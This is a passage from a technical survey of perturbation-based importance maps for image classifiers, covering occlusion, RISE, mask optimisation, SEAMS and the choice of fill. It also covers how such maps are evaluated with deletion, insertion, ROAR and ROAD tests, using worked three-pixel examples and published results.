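A wider square helps only if it covers both copies. Suppose the square covers two neighbouring pixels and each pixel's score is the average over the squares that contain it.

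| Order of the pixels in the image | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.863 | 0.482 | 0.101 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 |

In the first row, *a* and *b* now get credit, but *a* gets almost twice as much, only because *b* also shares a square with *c*. In the second row, no square covers both *a* and *b*, and all three pixels look equally weak.

The size of the square also determines how many times the network must run. Covering a 224 by 224 pixel photograph with separate 16 by 16 pixel squares takes 196 runs, plus one for the original. Microscope slides can have billions of pixels, so small squares would require too many runs. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) start with 16 large squares, split those whose effect is more than a quarter of the largest effect, and repeat. Their method needed a median of 176 runs per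 slide. But they acknowledge that duplicated evidence in separate regions can make each region look unimportant, so the method never splits those regions.

### Averaging over plausible contents

A grey square is also an arbitrary thing to put in a photograph. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, instead used conditional fills, as described for Shapley values, and averaged the output over the possible contents of the hidden patch *r*:

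p(class | x without r) = Σ_v P(r = v | rest of x) · p(class | x with r = v)

Here *v* is one possible content of the patch. The score is the log-odds of the class on the original image minus the log-odds from this average. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face was evidence for the class and parts of the body were evidence against it. Zintgraf and colleagues suspected that the white body supported the network's second choice, a white wolf.

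Nobody can compute the sum exactly, so they drew 10 samples per patch from a normal distribution that depended on the pixels in a narrow border around the patch. They did this for every position of a 10-by-10-pixel patch and averaged the scores where patches overlapped. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 46,225 positions, so it requires 462,250 runs. The three networks they tested took 20 to 70 minutes per photograph. They were surprised that hiding single pixels also had a measurable effect, but the signs of those scores were hard to interpret.

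With this kind of fill, a patch scores highly only if it matters to the classifier and is also hard to predict from its surroundings. The classifier ignores the fourth pixel, *d*, but *d* always matches *c*. If we hide *c* while *d* is visible and white, every plausible fill makes *c* white again, so *c* scores 0 although the classifier uses it. Giving predictable pixels lower scores is a defect for someone who wants to know which pixels the classifier uses, but Zintgraf and colleagues regard it as an advantage, and their maps did concentrate more on the object.

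### Random masks

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, hides many parts of the image at once, at random. A pixel's score is the expected class probability, given that the random mask keeps that pixel:

E_i = E[ p(x · M) | M_i = 1 ]

Here M is the mask, and the product blackens the pixels the mask removes. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) describes the procedure. The program fills a coarse grid with random zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the photograph and shifts it by a random amount. It runs the classifier on the masked photograph, multiplies the mask by the resulting probability *p*, and divides by *q*, the chance that a cell is kept. The average of these weighted masks is the importance map. For masks of zeros and ones, the average of p · M_i / q is exactly the conditional expectation above, because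 M_i is 1 in a fraction *q* of the masks.

The table gives the scores for the running example when the mask keeps each pixel half the time. It includes a pixel *d* that the classifier ignores and that has no connection with the other three pixels.

| Pixel | Mean probability when kept (RISE score) | Mean probability when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, and also *b* | 0.931 | 0.500 | 0.431 |
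| *c* | 0.766 | 0.665 | 0.101 |
| *d* | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0 |

RISE ranks *a* and *b* above *c*, because in half of the masks one of them is hidden and the other becomes decisive. But the ignored pixel still scores 0.716, the average probability over all masks. Every pixel's score includes this average, so the size of a score means little, though the ranking is still meaningful. Subtracting the mean probability over the masks that hide the pixel removes this offset. In this example, the resulting differences equal the Shapley values for the class probability, but in general the two methods weight the same changes differently.

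Measurements by Danese and colleagues show the effect of the common average. They combined four photographs into a grid and measured what share of the positive score fell on the photograph of the class being explained. The share was 25.0% for a random map, 28.0% for RISE and 65.5% for occlusion. However, on photographs of manufactured goods with outlined defects, RISE scored 0.923 at ranking defect pixels above nearby ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

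The ranking needs many masks, because neutral pixels can score too high by chance. If *d* happens to be visible more often in masks that also keep *a* or *b*, its score includes part of their effect. With 100 masks, *d* outranks *c* about a third of the time, compared with about 8% of the time with 1,000 masks and about 0.1% with 5,000. A photograph has many neutral regions, so some of them are likely to score too high.

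Sakowicz shows the effect in a picture with a dog at the top, a cat at the bottom right and nothing relevant at the bottom left. As he raised the chance of keeping each cell to 0.9, the bottom-left cell appeared together with the dog more often, and its score for "dog" approached the score of the dog's cell. The cat's cell was less affected, because a visible cat lowers the probability of "dog".

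Masks can also cut an object in two. In a photograph of several goldfish, Sakowicz drew a cell border through the fish with the highest score, and a different fish then scored highest. RISE's random shifts reduce this problem by moving the borders. Smaller cells locate evidence more precisely but cut up more objects. Sakowicz also found that very small cells gave noisy maps unless he used more than 10,000 masks.

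### Searching for the best mask

Most random masks are uninformative, so one can search for a good mask instead. Fong and Vedaldi proposed this in 2017. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, summarise the objective as

maximise over m: E_u[ p(x · m + u · (1 − m)) ] − λ · Σ_i m_i

The mask value m_i lies between 0 and 1, *u* is the fill, and λ is the penalty for keeping a pixel. A program starts with some mask, computes the derivative of the objective with respect to every mask value, changes the mask slightly in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats. A second version instead lowers the probability as far as possible while replacing as little of the image as possible.

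The best mask depends on the penalty λ. In the running example, with masks of zeros and ones and a black fill, the best mask keeps *c* together with *a* or *b* if λ is below 0.101. Between 0.101 and 0.863 it keeps only *a* or only *b*, and above 0.863 it keeps nothing. Users have no natural way to choose λ. In 2019, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi therefore fixed the area of the mask and searched for the mask of that area with the highest output. The best one-pixel mask keeps *a* or *b*, and the best two-pixel mask keeps *c* and either *a* or *b*. An area such as 10% of the photograph is easier to understand than a value of λ, and repeating the search for several areas shows how much of the image the classifier needs.

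Masks with intermediate values create another ambiguity. Keeping half of *a* and half of *b* makes *a* + *b* equal to 1, so it gives the same probability as keeping all of *a*, with the same total penalty. The two masks therefore score equally under the objective, even though values of 0.5 and 0.5 suggest moderate importance for both pixels, while 1 and 0 suggest strong importance for one.

A worse problem is that the search can find a mask whose own shape affects the prediction. Fong and Vedaldi found that unrestricted masks produce artefacts, which Kolek and colleagues explain as artificial edges. Sharp borders between kept and replaced pixels can form a pattern that raises the class's score even though the pattern isn't in the photograph. The usual remedy is to make the mask smooth by enlarging a coarse mask and penalising differences between neighbouring values. However, a smooth mask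 can't separate fine details, such as a cat's whiskers, from the background between them.

Kolek and colleagues avoid smoothing by writing the image as a sum of shearlets, which are small elongated patterns with various positions, sizes and directions. They then mask the shearlets instead of the pixels, and the mask determines how much of each shearlet to keep. They prove that this can't create new edges in an idealised continuous image. The result is a simplified image containing the edges and textures needed for the classifier's prediction. It is often more informative than a smooth blob, but it doesn't give one score per pixel.

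Removing pixels leads to more artefacts than keeping them, according to *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. With 1,000 classes, a mask can easily lower the probability of one class by accidentally raising that of any of the other 999. A mask is much less likely to raise the probability of one particular class by accident.

### SEAMS

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a recent version of the search. SEAMS looks for a small set of pixels that keeps a chosen output close to its original value. The output can be a class probability or one of the network's internal representations of the image.

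SEAMS learns one unrestricted number ℓ_i per pixel and a budget α, which starts at 0.25. It computes the mask in three steps:

u_i = ln(1 + exp(ℓ_i)), then v_i = α · u_i / mean(u), then M_i = min(1, v_i)

The first step makes every value positive, the second scales the values so that they average α, and the third caps them at 1. Raising one pixel's value therefore lowers the mask at the others. For example, if three pixels have u = (4, 1, 1) and α is 0.5, the mask is (1, 0.25, 0.25). Raising the first value to 10 changes the mask to (1, 0.125, 0.125), even though the other two values of u stayed the same. During the search, this tends to push the mask towards zeros and ones.

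The fill has two parts, so the classifier receives a mixture of three images:

x̃ = M · x + D · x_distorted + B · x_blurred, with D = min(1 − M, α) and B = 1 − M − D

The distorted image is a copy of the photograph that has been randomly rotated, swirled and recoloured, with some rectangles removed. The blurred image keeps only the coarse layout. With a budget of 0.1, a pixel outside the mask becomes one tenth distorted copy and nine tenths blur. The blur prevents the artefacts that large empty areas cause, and the distorted copy discourages masks that rely on colours and textures still visible through the blur. SEAMS makes both images from the photograph, so it needs no others.

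The search then minimises

E[ ‖g(A(x̃)) − g(x)‖² ] + 2α

where *g* is the output to preserve and A is a random crop, rotation and change of colour, so that the mask has to work under moderate changes. If *g* is the class probability, letting it slip by 0.1 costs 0.01, as much as enlarging the budget by 0.5% of the image, or about 250 pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224. The squared error also penalises a mask that raises the probability above its original value. Fong and Vedaldi's objective rewards such a mask, so it can favour one that removes evidence against the class.

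A vision transformer gave a photograph of a sundae a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". SEAMS selected the white scoop for "ice cream" and the brown drizzle for "chocolate sauce", with budgets of 1.6% and 1.4% of the image. In a basket of strawberries, it tends to select only one or a few, because those are enough for the prediction.

Trędowicz and colleagues compared the method with nine others by removing or keeping pixels in order of their scores. The table gives the results for the transformer ViT-B/16. They filled the missing pixels with the average colour for the first row, and for the other rows they interpolated between the remaining pixels and added a little noise.

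| Test | SEAMS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first (higher is better) | 68.1 | 61.9 (DAVE) |
| Class probability with the top 10% of pixels kept | 74.2% | 56.4% (DAVE) |
| Class probability with the top 20% kept | 80.2% | 75.3% (integrated gradients) |
| Removing the highest-ranked pixels first (lower is better) | 39.7 | 23.2 (LeGrad) |

SEAMS wins the first three tests and clearly loses the last, as one would expect from a method that searches for sufficient pixels. If a mask selects one strawberry in a basket, removing that strawberry first leaves the others, just as removing *a* leaves *b*.

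The 10% result needs some caution because interpolation can rebuild much of a photograph from evenly scattered pixels, so the test partly favors maps that spread their high scores. In a separate test on 100 photographs with a smaller transformer, keeping the top 10% of SEAMS pixels gave a probability of 58.8%, compared with 51.6% for a random 10% scattered over the photograph and 28.3% for integrated gradients. On another set of 100 photographs, a search of 50 steps gave 79.6% and took 5 seconds per image, while the usual 500 steps gave 73.1% and took 49 seconds. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels, which lowers the result when the test requires keeping 10%.

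Repeating the search with a different random start gave a similar but not identical region. For the smaller transformer, the overlap between two runs averaged 0.62 on the measure used to test LeGrad. The overlap between that transformer's regions and a convolutional network's averaged only 0.13, even though each region preserved its own network's output well. Two classifiers can therefore reach the same answer from largely different pixels.

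### When several regions are enough

Runs may disagree partly because an image can have more than one smallest sufficient region. In the running example, with a cutoff of 0.5, either *a* or *b* was enough, but the smallest necessary region contained both. If revealing more of the image never lowers the probability, every necessary region must contain at least one pixel from every sufficient region. Otherwise, removing the necessary region would leave some sufficient region intact.

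*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) deals with the lack of a unique answer by listing several sufficient regions that don't overlap, called sufficient input subsets. The method repeatedly hides the pixel whose removal lowers the output least, until nothing is left. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the output passes a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.85, it might hide *a* first, since *a* and *b* are tied. It then hides *c*, because *b* alone still gives 0.881, and finally *b*. Restoring *b* passes the cutoff, so *b* is the first region. The method then repeats the procedure without *b*, finds *a*, and stops because *c* alone gives only 0.119. A user has to see both regions to learn that the evidence is duplicated.

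In real photographs, a sufficient region can be unrecognisable to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, found that networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 stayed confident with 95% of each image hidden, even though people could not recognise anything in the scattered pixels that remained. Networks trained from scratch on such pixels also classified new images well, so the pixels carry real statistical information about the class, at least in CIFAR-10, and are not just a quirk of the search.

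Forcing masks to be smooth prevents some false patterns, but it also rules out scattered evidence that the classifier can use. A neat region around an animal's head is therefore partly a result of the smoothing, and the classifier might need only a few hundred scattered pixels.

### The rate-distortion definition and its cost

MacDonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, define sufficiency without requiring the output to pass a cutoff for one particular fill. They borrow terms from data compression. Keep the pixels in a set T, replace all the others with random values, and call the result y. Apart from a constant factor, the distortion is the average squared change in the output:

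D(T) = E[ (p(x) − p(y))² ]

The rate is the size of the smallest set whose distortion is below a chosen limit. In the running example, with replacement values drawn uniformly between black and white, keeping only *a* gives a distortion of 0.002, and keeping only *c* gives 0.035. With a limit of 0.01, the rate is one pixel, and *a* and *b* are equally good answers. SEAMS uses a similar trade-off between squared error and size, with its own fill and a soft mask.

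Finding the smallest set exactly is infeasible for photographs, since 50,176 pixels have 2^50,176 subsets. Wäldchen, MacDonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, show that an efficient method is unlikely to exist in general. They studied classifiers built from logic gates, with inputs of 0 or 1, and asked whether some set of at most *k* inputs fixes the output with a given probability when the rest are random. This problem is complete for the class NP^PP and is believed to be much harder than NP-complete problems. Even checking one set exactly requires counting over a huge number of ways to fill in the other inputs.

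Sampling makes it easier to check a region if a small error in the probability is acceptable, but finding the smallest region is still hard, even approximately. Returning all *d* inputs gives a set at most *d* times as large as the smallest one, and unless P = NP, no fast program can always do much better. These results concern the worst case, and a trained network may be easier. Still, a region reported as the "smallest" is normally small but not guaranteed to be the smallest.

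### Causes and responsibility

A definition from the theory of causation gives each pixel a number, which regions alone don't do. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) observe that something can be a cause even if removing it alone changes nothing. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote is decisive. But if five voters switched sides, the count would be 6 to 5, and each of the remaining six votes would be decisive. Something's degree of responsibility is 1 / (*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it decisive. Here *k* is 5, so each of the 11 voters has a responsibility of 1/6.

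For an image, we can count how many other pixels have to be hidden before hiding this one takes the probability below a cutoff.

| Cutoff | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Responsibility solves the problem that occlusion could not, because *a* and *b* each get credit once the other is hidden. Its weakness is that changing the cutoff can reverse the ranking. At a cutoff of 0.5, *c* can never be decisive, but at 0.9 it is decisive by itself.

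*Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), a later paper by Chockler and Halpern, applies a definition of explanation that Halpern had proposed earlier. Roughly, a set of pixel values explains an output if it guarantees that output across a specified collection of images, no smaller part of the set does, and the values are involved in causing the output. The explanation can change with the collection. If the collection is all eight black-and-white versions of the three-pixel image and the cutoff is 0.9, one explanation is that *a* and *c* are white. If it contains only images in which *c* is white, *a* being white is enough. Chockler and Halpern argue that the definition also covers the absence of something, such as when the classifier labels a scan "no tumour". Occlusion has trouble with such cases because there is no tumour to hide.

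### What to put in place of the hidden pixels

All these definitions depend on the fill. The table shows the class probability in the running example under four fills. For random brightness, the probability is an average. Blurring an all-white image leaves it white.

| Fill | *a* and *b* replaced | All three replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.119 | 0.018 |
| Random brightness from 0 to 1 | 0.897 | 0.810 |
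| Mid-grey | 0.982 | 0.953 |
| Blurred copy | 0.982 | 0.982 |

At a cutoff of 0.5, *a* and *b* form a necessary region only with the black fill. With a grey fill, the classifier is more than 95% confident even when no original pixel is left, so the empty region counts as sufficient. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions an early alternative from Zhou and colleagues, who covered the image with patches of random pixel values instead of a grey square.

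The choice of fill also makes a large difference for trained networks. Trędowicz and colleagues took masks that SEAMS had made for ten photographs and replaced everything outside them with grey or with blur. The class probability averaged 0.682 with grey and 0.934 with blur. For a spaniel it was 0.341 with grey and 0.932 with blur, so the network evidently relied partly on the blurred surroundings. They conclude that the masks preserve the output under the kind of fill used in the search, but that the selected pixels are sufficient only together with that fill.

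A more general objection to simple fills is that a photograph with a grey square or a patch of noise is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response may reveal little about how it treats ordinary photographs. Yi and colleagues show this with a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, and the normally distributed fill that Zintgraf and colleagues had used. Replacing the bird lowered the class probability from 0.44 to 0.19, but replacing a piece of background lowered it further, to 0.16. An occlusion map would therefore rank the background above the bird, apparently because the fill itself affected the prediction.

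*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* answers the objection by using a second network to fill the gap with plausible content. The method learns a probability of dropping each pixel. At each step it draws random masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps to match the remaining pixels, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. This takes about a minute per photograph. The paper compared three simple fills (the average colour, a blur and random colours) with three that use the surrounding pixels, on 1,971 photographs. With the strongest generative network, the smallest share of the selected region fell outside the box around the object. This result favours generated fills only if the classifier relied on the object.

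The paper also counted how many pixels each method had to replace to weaken the prediction by a given amount, and maps made with generated fills needed the fewest. The test used the strongest painting network to replace pixels, which gives maps made with that network an advantage. But maps made with the two weaker context-based fills also beat those made with simple fills, so this advantage can't fully explain the result.

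Yi and colleagues object that the painting network produces only one picture for each gap, while a fair average needs many. They trained a network to generate varied patches from the surrounding pixels. When this network replaced the ptarmigan's background, the classifier's output hardly changed, and the map highlighted the bird.

Kolek and colleagues reject painted fills for a different reason. If the painting network restores a missing part well, the mask can leave that part out even though the classifier relies on it. For instance, if the mask removes a car's wheel, the network can paint it back. They use noise instead and accept that the classifier then receives unnatural images.

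As with Shapley values, fills that ignore the rest of the photograph are better for finding out which pixels the classifier uses. The main risk is that the classifier responds to the fill itself, and the simplest safeguard is to repeat the search with several fills. A region that is sufficient with blur, grey and noise is much better evidence than one that is sufficient only with a particular fill.

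## Experiments that delete or restore pixels in photographs

If an importance map correctly identifies the pixels a classifier depends on, replacing the highest-scoring pixels should change the class probability more than replacing other pixels does. Researchers can test this on any photograph and map without knowing the correct scores. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) call this test the predominant way to evaluate importance maps for image classifiers.

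### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed the most common version in 2018, together with RISE. To compute the deletion score, a program sorts the pixels from highest to lowest importance score, replaces them with a fill a few at a time, and records the class probability after each step until no original pixels are left. The deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A good ranking should make the curve fall early, so a lower score is better.

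For the insertion score, the program starts from the fill alone and restores the original pixels in the same order. The curve should rise early, so a higher score is better. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), for example, ran both tests on 500 images with a heavily blurred copy as the fill, changing 1.8% of the pixels at each step, for 56 steps per curve.

In the running example, each curve has only four points. If we delete the pixels in the order *a*, *b*, *c* with a black fill, the class probability goes from 0.982 to 0.982, 0.119 and 0.018. The trapezoid rule joins these points with straight lines, which gives the first and last values half weight:

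(0.982/2 + 0.982 + 0.119 + 0.018/2) / 3 = 0.534

Dividing by 3, the number of steps, keeps the result between 0 and 1. Swapping *a* and *b* never changes a score, so three orders cover all the possibilities.

| Order | Method that gives this order | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | integrated gradients, Shapley values | 0.534 | 0.754 | 0.220 |
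| *a*, *c*, *b* | search for the best mask of each size | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | derivative | 0.754 | 0.534 | −0.220 |

The best order for insertion is the worst for deletion. Once *a* is visible, restoring *b* adds nothing because it repeats the same evidence, but restoring *c* raises the probability to its maximum, so *c* should come second for insertion. For deletion, *b* should come second, because the probability stays high until both *a* and *b* are gone. Insertion therefore favours rankings that start with a sufficient region, while deletion favours rankings that start with a necessary one.

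Many papers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. If both tests use the same fill, deleting pixels in one order produces the same images as inserting them in the reverse order, so reversing a ranking swaps its two scores. A random ranking therefore gets a difference of 0 on average, which makes 0 a convenient reference point. But the order *a*, *c*, *b* also gets 0, even though no other order has a higher insertion score.

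*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that this kind of conflict also arises between several published criteria. Two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, come from work on text and test a selected region instead of a whole ranking. Sufficiency is the fall in class probability when only the region is kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the region is removed, so higher is better. The region containing *a* and *b* has a sufficiency of 0.101 and a comprehensiveness of 0.863. The region containing *a* and *c* has values of 0 and 0.101, so it scores better on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness.

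Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring explanations to be faithful doesn't settle such choices, and that evaluators have to justify them by what the explanation is for. Deletion suits someone who wants to know what to cover up so that the classifier stops detecting a class, while insertion suits someone who wants to know how little evidence the classifier needs.

### Pixel flipping

The idea is older than these two scores. Bach and colleagues proposed it for black-and-white images, where "flipping" a pixel means changing it from one colour to the other. Samek, Binder and colleagues extended it to colour photographs in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned* (2017). They summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the formula:

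AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · average over images of Σ_k [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after *k* removals, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *L*. The average fall in probability should be large if the highest-scoring pixels are removed first. In the running example, the order *a*, *b*, *c* gives falls of 0, 0.863 and 0.964, so its AOPC is 0.457. The order *c*, *a*, *b* gives an AOPC of 0.292.

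The test can also remove the lowest-scoring pixels first. The output should then hardly change, so a low AOPC is good. Another variant, IROF, divides the photograph into regions and removes them in order of their mean score, as Akter et al. (2026) explain in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*.

Samek, Binder and colleagues replaced small regions with random colours. Selvaraj, Veloso and Rosenthal (2018), in *Classifier-Based Evaluation of Image Feature Importance*, object that random colours can add evidence as well as remove it. If the prediction changes from "dog" to "cat", the classifier may have lost sight of the dog, or it may have started to detect a cat. They also point out that the procedure needs 1,000 runs of the classifier to evaluate one map of one image. Their alternative keeps only the top-scoring pixels, for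 instance 5% of them, on top of a blurred or black base image:

gain = [ p(base with top pixels) − p(base) ] / [ p(original) − p(base) ]

With a black base, keeping only *a* gives a gain of 0.895, and keeping only *c* gives 0.105. Testing this single point on the insertion curve is much faster than computing the whole curve, but it does not test the rest of the ranking.

Researchers still use pixel flipping, but sometimes measure a different output of the classifier. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) measures how much the class logit falls. This has the weakness described earlier, that the logit can fall because of a term all classes share, even if no probability changes.

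### Retraining the classifier: ROAR

As with occlusion, the class probability might fall only because the altered image is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

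Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), scores the pixels in every training and test photograph and replaces the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean colour. It then trains new networks from scratch on the altered photographs. If the importance method is good, the new networks should be much less accurate. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered sets of images, and trained five networks for each setting. As controls, they used a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the classifier.

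The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of which were informative. A deliberately bad ranking put the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

On photographs, the plain derivative, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averaged 15 maps, did worse than a single map. Two similar methods did far better than random. One squares each noisy map before averaging, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the noisy maps.

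ROAR tests new networks that can learn to use other evidence, so these results don't show that the base methods misdescribe the original classifier. Suppose a map correctly shows that a classifier relies on pixel *c* and ignores pixel *d*, which always has the same brightness. After ROAR removes *c*, the new network can learn the same information from *d*, so its accuracy stays the same and the correct map looks useless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that inputs can be redundant, and recommend testing several levels of removal so that a sudden drop in accuracy shows when the last copy has gone.

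The ROAR paper also argues that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. That inference is less secure, because a map could highlight pixels that predict the class well but that the original classifier ignores. ROAR is better suited to finding which pixels carry information about the class than to explaining one trained classifier.

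### Removed pixels that reveal the class: ROAD

Retrained networks can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which the classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A sensible map highlights the object, so removing the top-scoring pixels leaves a grey hole on one side. A retrained network can tell the class from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the test rates the sensible map poorly.

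They analyse this with mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the photograph after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The term I(C; x′ | M) is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The mask's shape adds I(C; M), and we subtract I(C; M | x′), the part of that information that the filled photograph doesn't reveal.

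If the object is equally often on the left and the right, the mask reveals 1 bit, enough to identify the class. A plain grey fill leaves the mask visible in the photograph, so the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit and a retrained network can always be right. If the fill hid the mask perfectly, the sum would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and accuracy would drop to chance.

This leak can only raise a retrained network's accuracy. When the highest-scoring pixels are removed first, a fall in accuracy counts in a map's favor, so the leak makes the map look worse. It makes the map look better when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first. This helps explain why the two removal orders often give conflicting results.

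ROAD ("remove and debias") makes the hole harder to see by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adding a little noise. Rong and colleagues found that this fill made the results from the two removal orders more consistent. Retraining also made little difference with this fill, so ROAD skips it, which reduces computation by up to 99% and means the test is run on the original classifier.

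*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar. If the removed pixels are scattered, the pixels left between them still show most of the picture, but removing a solid block of the same area takes away everything inside it. A method that produces broad blobs can therefore score well without being more faithful.

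### Do the tests agree?

Tomsett and colleagues checked the reliability of the tests themselves. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and scored four importance methods on all 10,000 test images, removing up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels. They also included an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

When the highest-scoring pixels were replaced first, the best method depended on the replacement colour. The derivative times the pixel value worked best with the mean colour, and an approximation of Shapley values worked best with random colours. When the lowest-scoring pixels were replaced first, the ranking of the methods reversed, and the edge detector was one of the two best. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information.

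Negative scores also caused trouble, because a method that gives them ranks the strongest evidence against the class lowest, rather than the least important pixels. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, these methods did worse than random, although they did better than random on images the network was less sure about. When a prediction is already almost certain, removing evidence against it can hardly raise the probability.

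Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently a test ranks the methods from image to image. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, when the top 100 pixels were replaced with the mean colour. Using random colours instead lowered it to 0.22. Excluding the edge detector, which was easy to rank, lowered the two values to 0.37 and 0.13. So even a precise average over 10,000 images is a poor guide to which method will do best on the next image. The study covers one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that the tests can be unreliable, not that they always are.

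Larger networks have similar problems. Cohen and colleagues tested three convolutional networks and a vision transformer with three common fills. Deleting pixels often failed to separate real importance maps from random ones on all four networks, and filling with the mean colour often failed on the three convolutional networks. SmoothGrad ranked first in the standard tests on the convolutional networks, though it did poorly in ROAR. Cohen and colleagues suspect that removing SmoothGrad's scattered high-scoring pixels produces especially unnatural images. If so, tests without retraining can favour scattered maps, the opposite of the bias in ROAR and ROAD.

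Their alternative uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the top-scoring 10% to 50% of the photograph so that it shows the classifier's second most likely class. A map does well if the prediction changes to that class and the evidence for the new prediction lies mostly in the repainted area or where there was already evidence for that class. This test separated real maps from random ones better, ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad above SmoothGrad, and agreed more closely with people's preferences.

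The image generator handles isolated pixels poorly, so the test uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A solid region also gives the generator more room to draw a convincing new object, whether or not the classifier relied on that region. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because beyond that the generator often adds another object. A map can also match people's preferences and still be wrong about the classifier.

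Some photographs allow a more natural fill. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) studies edited photographs and replaces the region being tested with the same region of the unedited original. This keeps the image realistic, but most photographs have no matching version to copy from.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) notes that deletion and insertion tests don't check whether a map distinguishes one class from a similar one. A map that highlights a whole cat could score well for "tiger cat" without showing why the classifier didn't choose "tabby". *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, found that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually rank methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, an obviously wrong map that can beat leading methods on existing measures.

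### Two comparisons from 2026

Recent papers still rely on these tests, usually together with others. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) presents Reveal-IG, a variant of integrated gradients. It starts with very noisy images rather than a single baseline image and gradually concentrates them around the photograph, averaging the classifier's output over many noisy images at each step. The scores add up to the change in this average output.

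They compared it with seven other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. For deletion and insertion, they used a blurred fill and measured the logit. They ranked the pixels once by positive scores only and once by the absolute value of the scores. They also measured Sensitivity-n, which is how well the total score of a random set of pixels predicts the effect of removing them, and the share of the positive score that lay on the object.

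| Test (high is good) | ResNet-50: Reveal-IG | ResNet-50: best other method | ViT-B/16: Reveal-IG | ViT-B/16: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion, positive scores only | 0.234 | 0.104 (Guided IG) | 0.495 | 0.269 (Blur-IG) |
| Insertion minus deletion, by magnitude | 0.196 | 0.199 (Blur-IG) | 0.377 | 0.366 (Blur-IG) |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.080 | 0.036 (Guided IG) | 0.081 | 0.034 (Guided IG) |
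| Share of positive score on the object | 0.596 | 0.614 (IDG) | 0.555 | 0.536 (IDG) |

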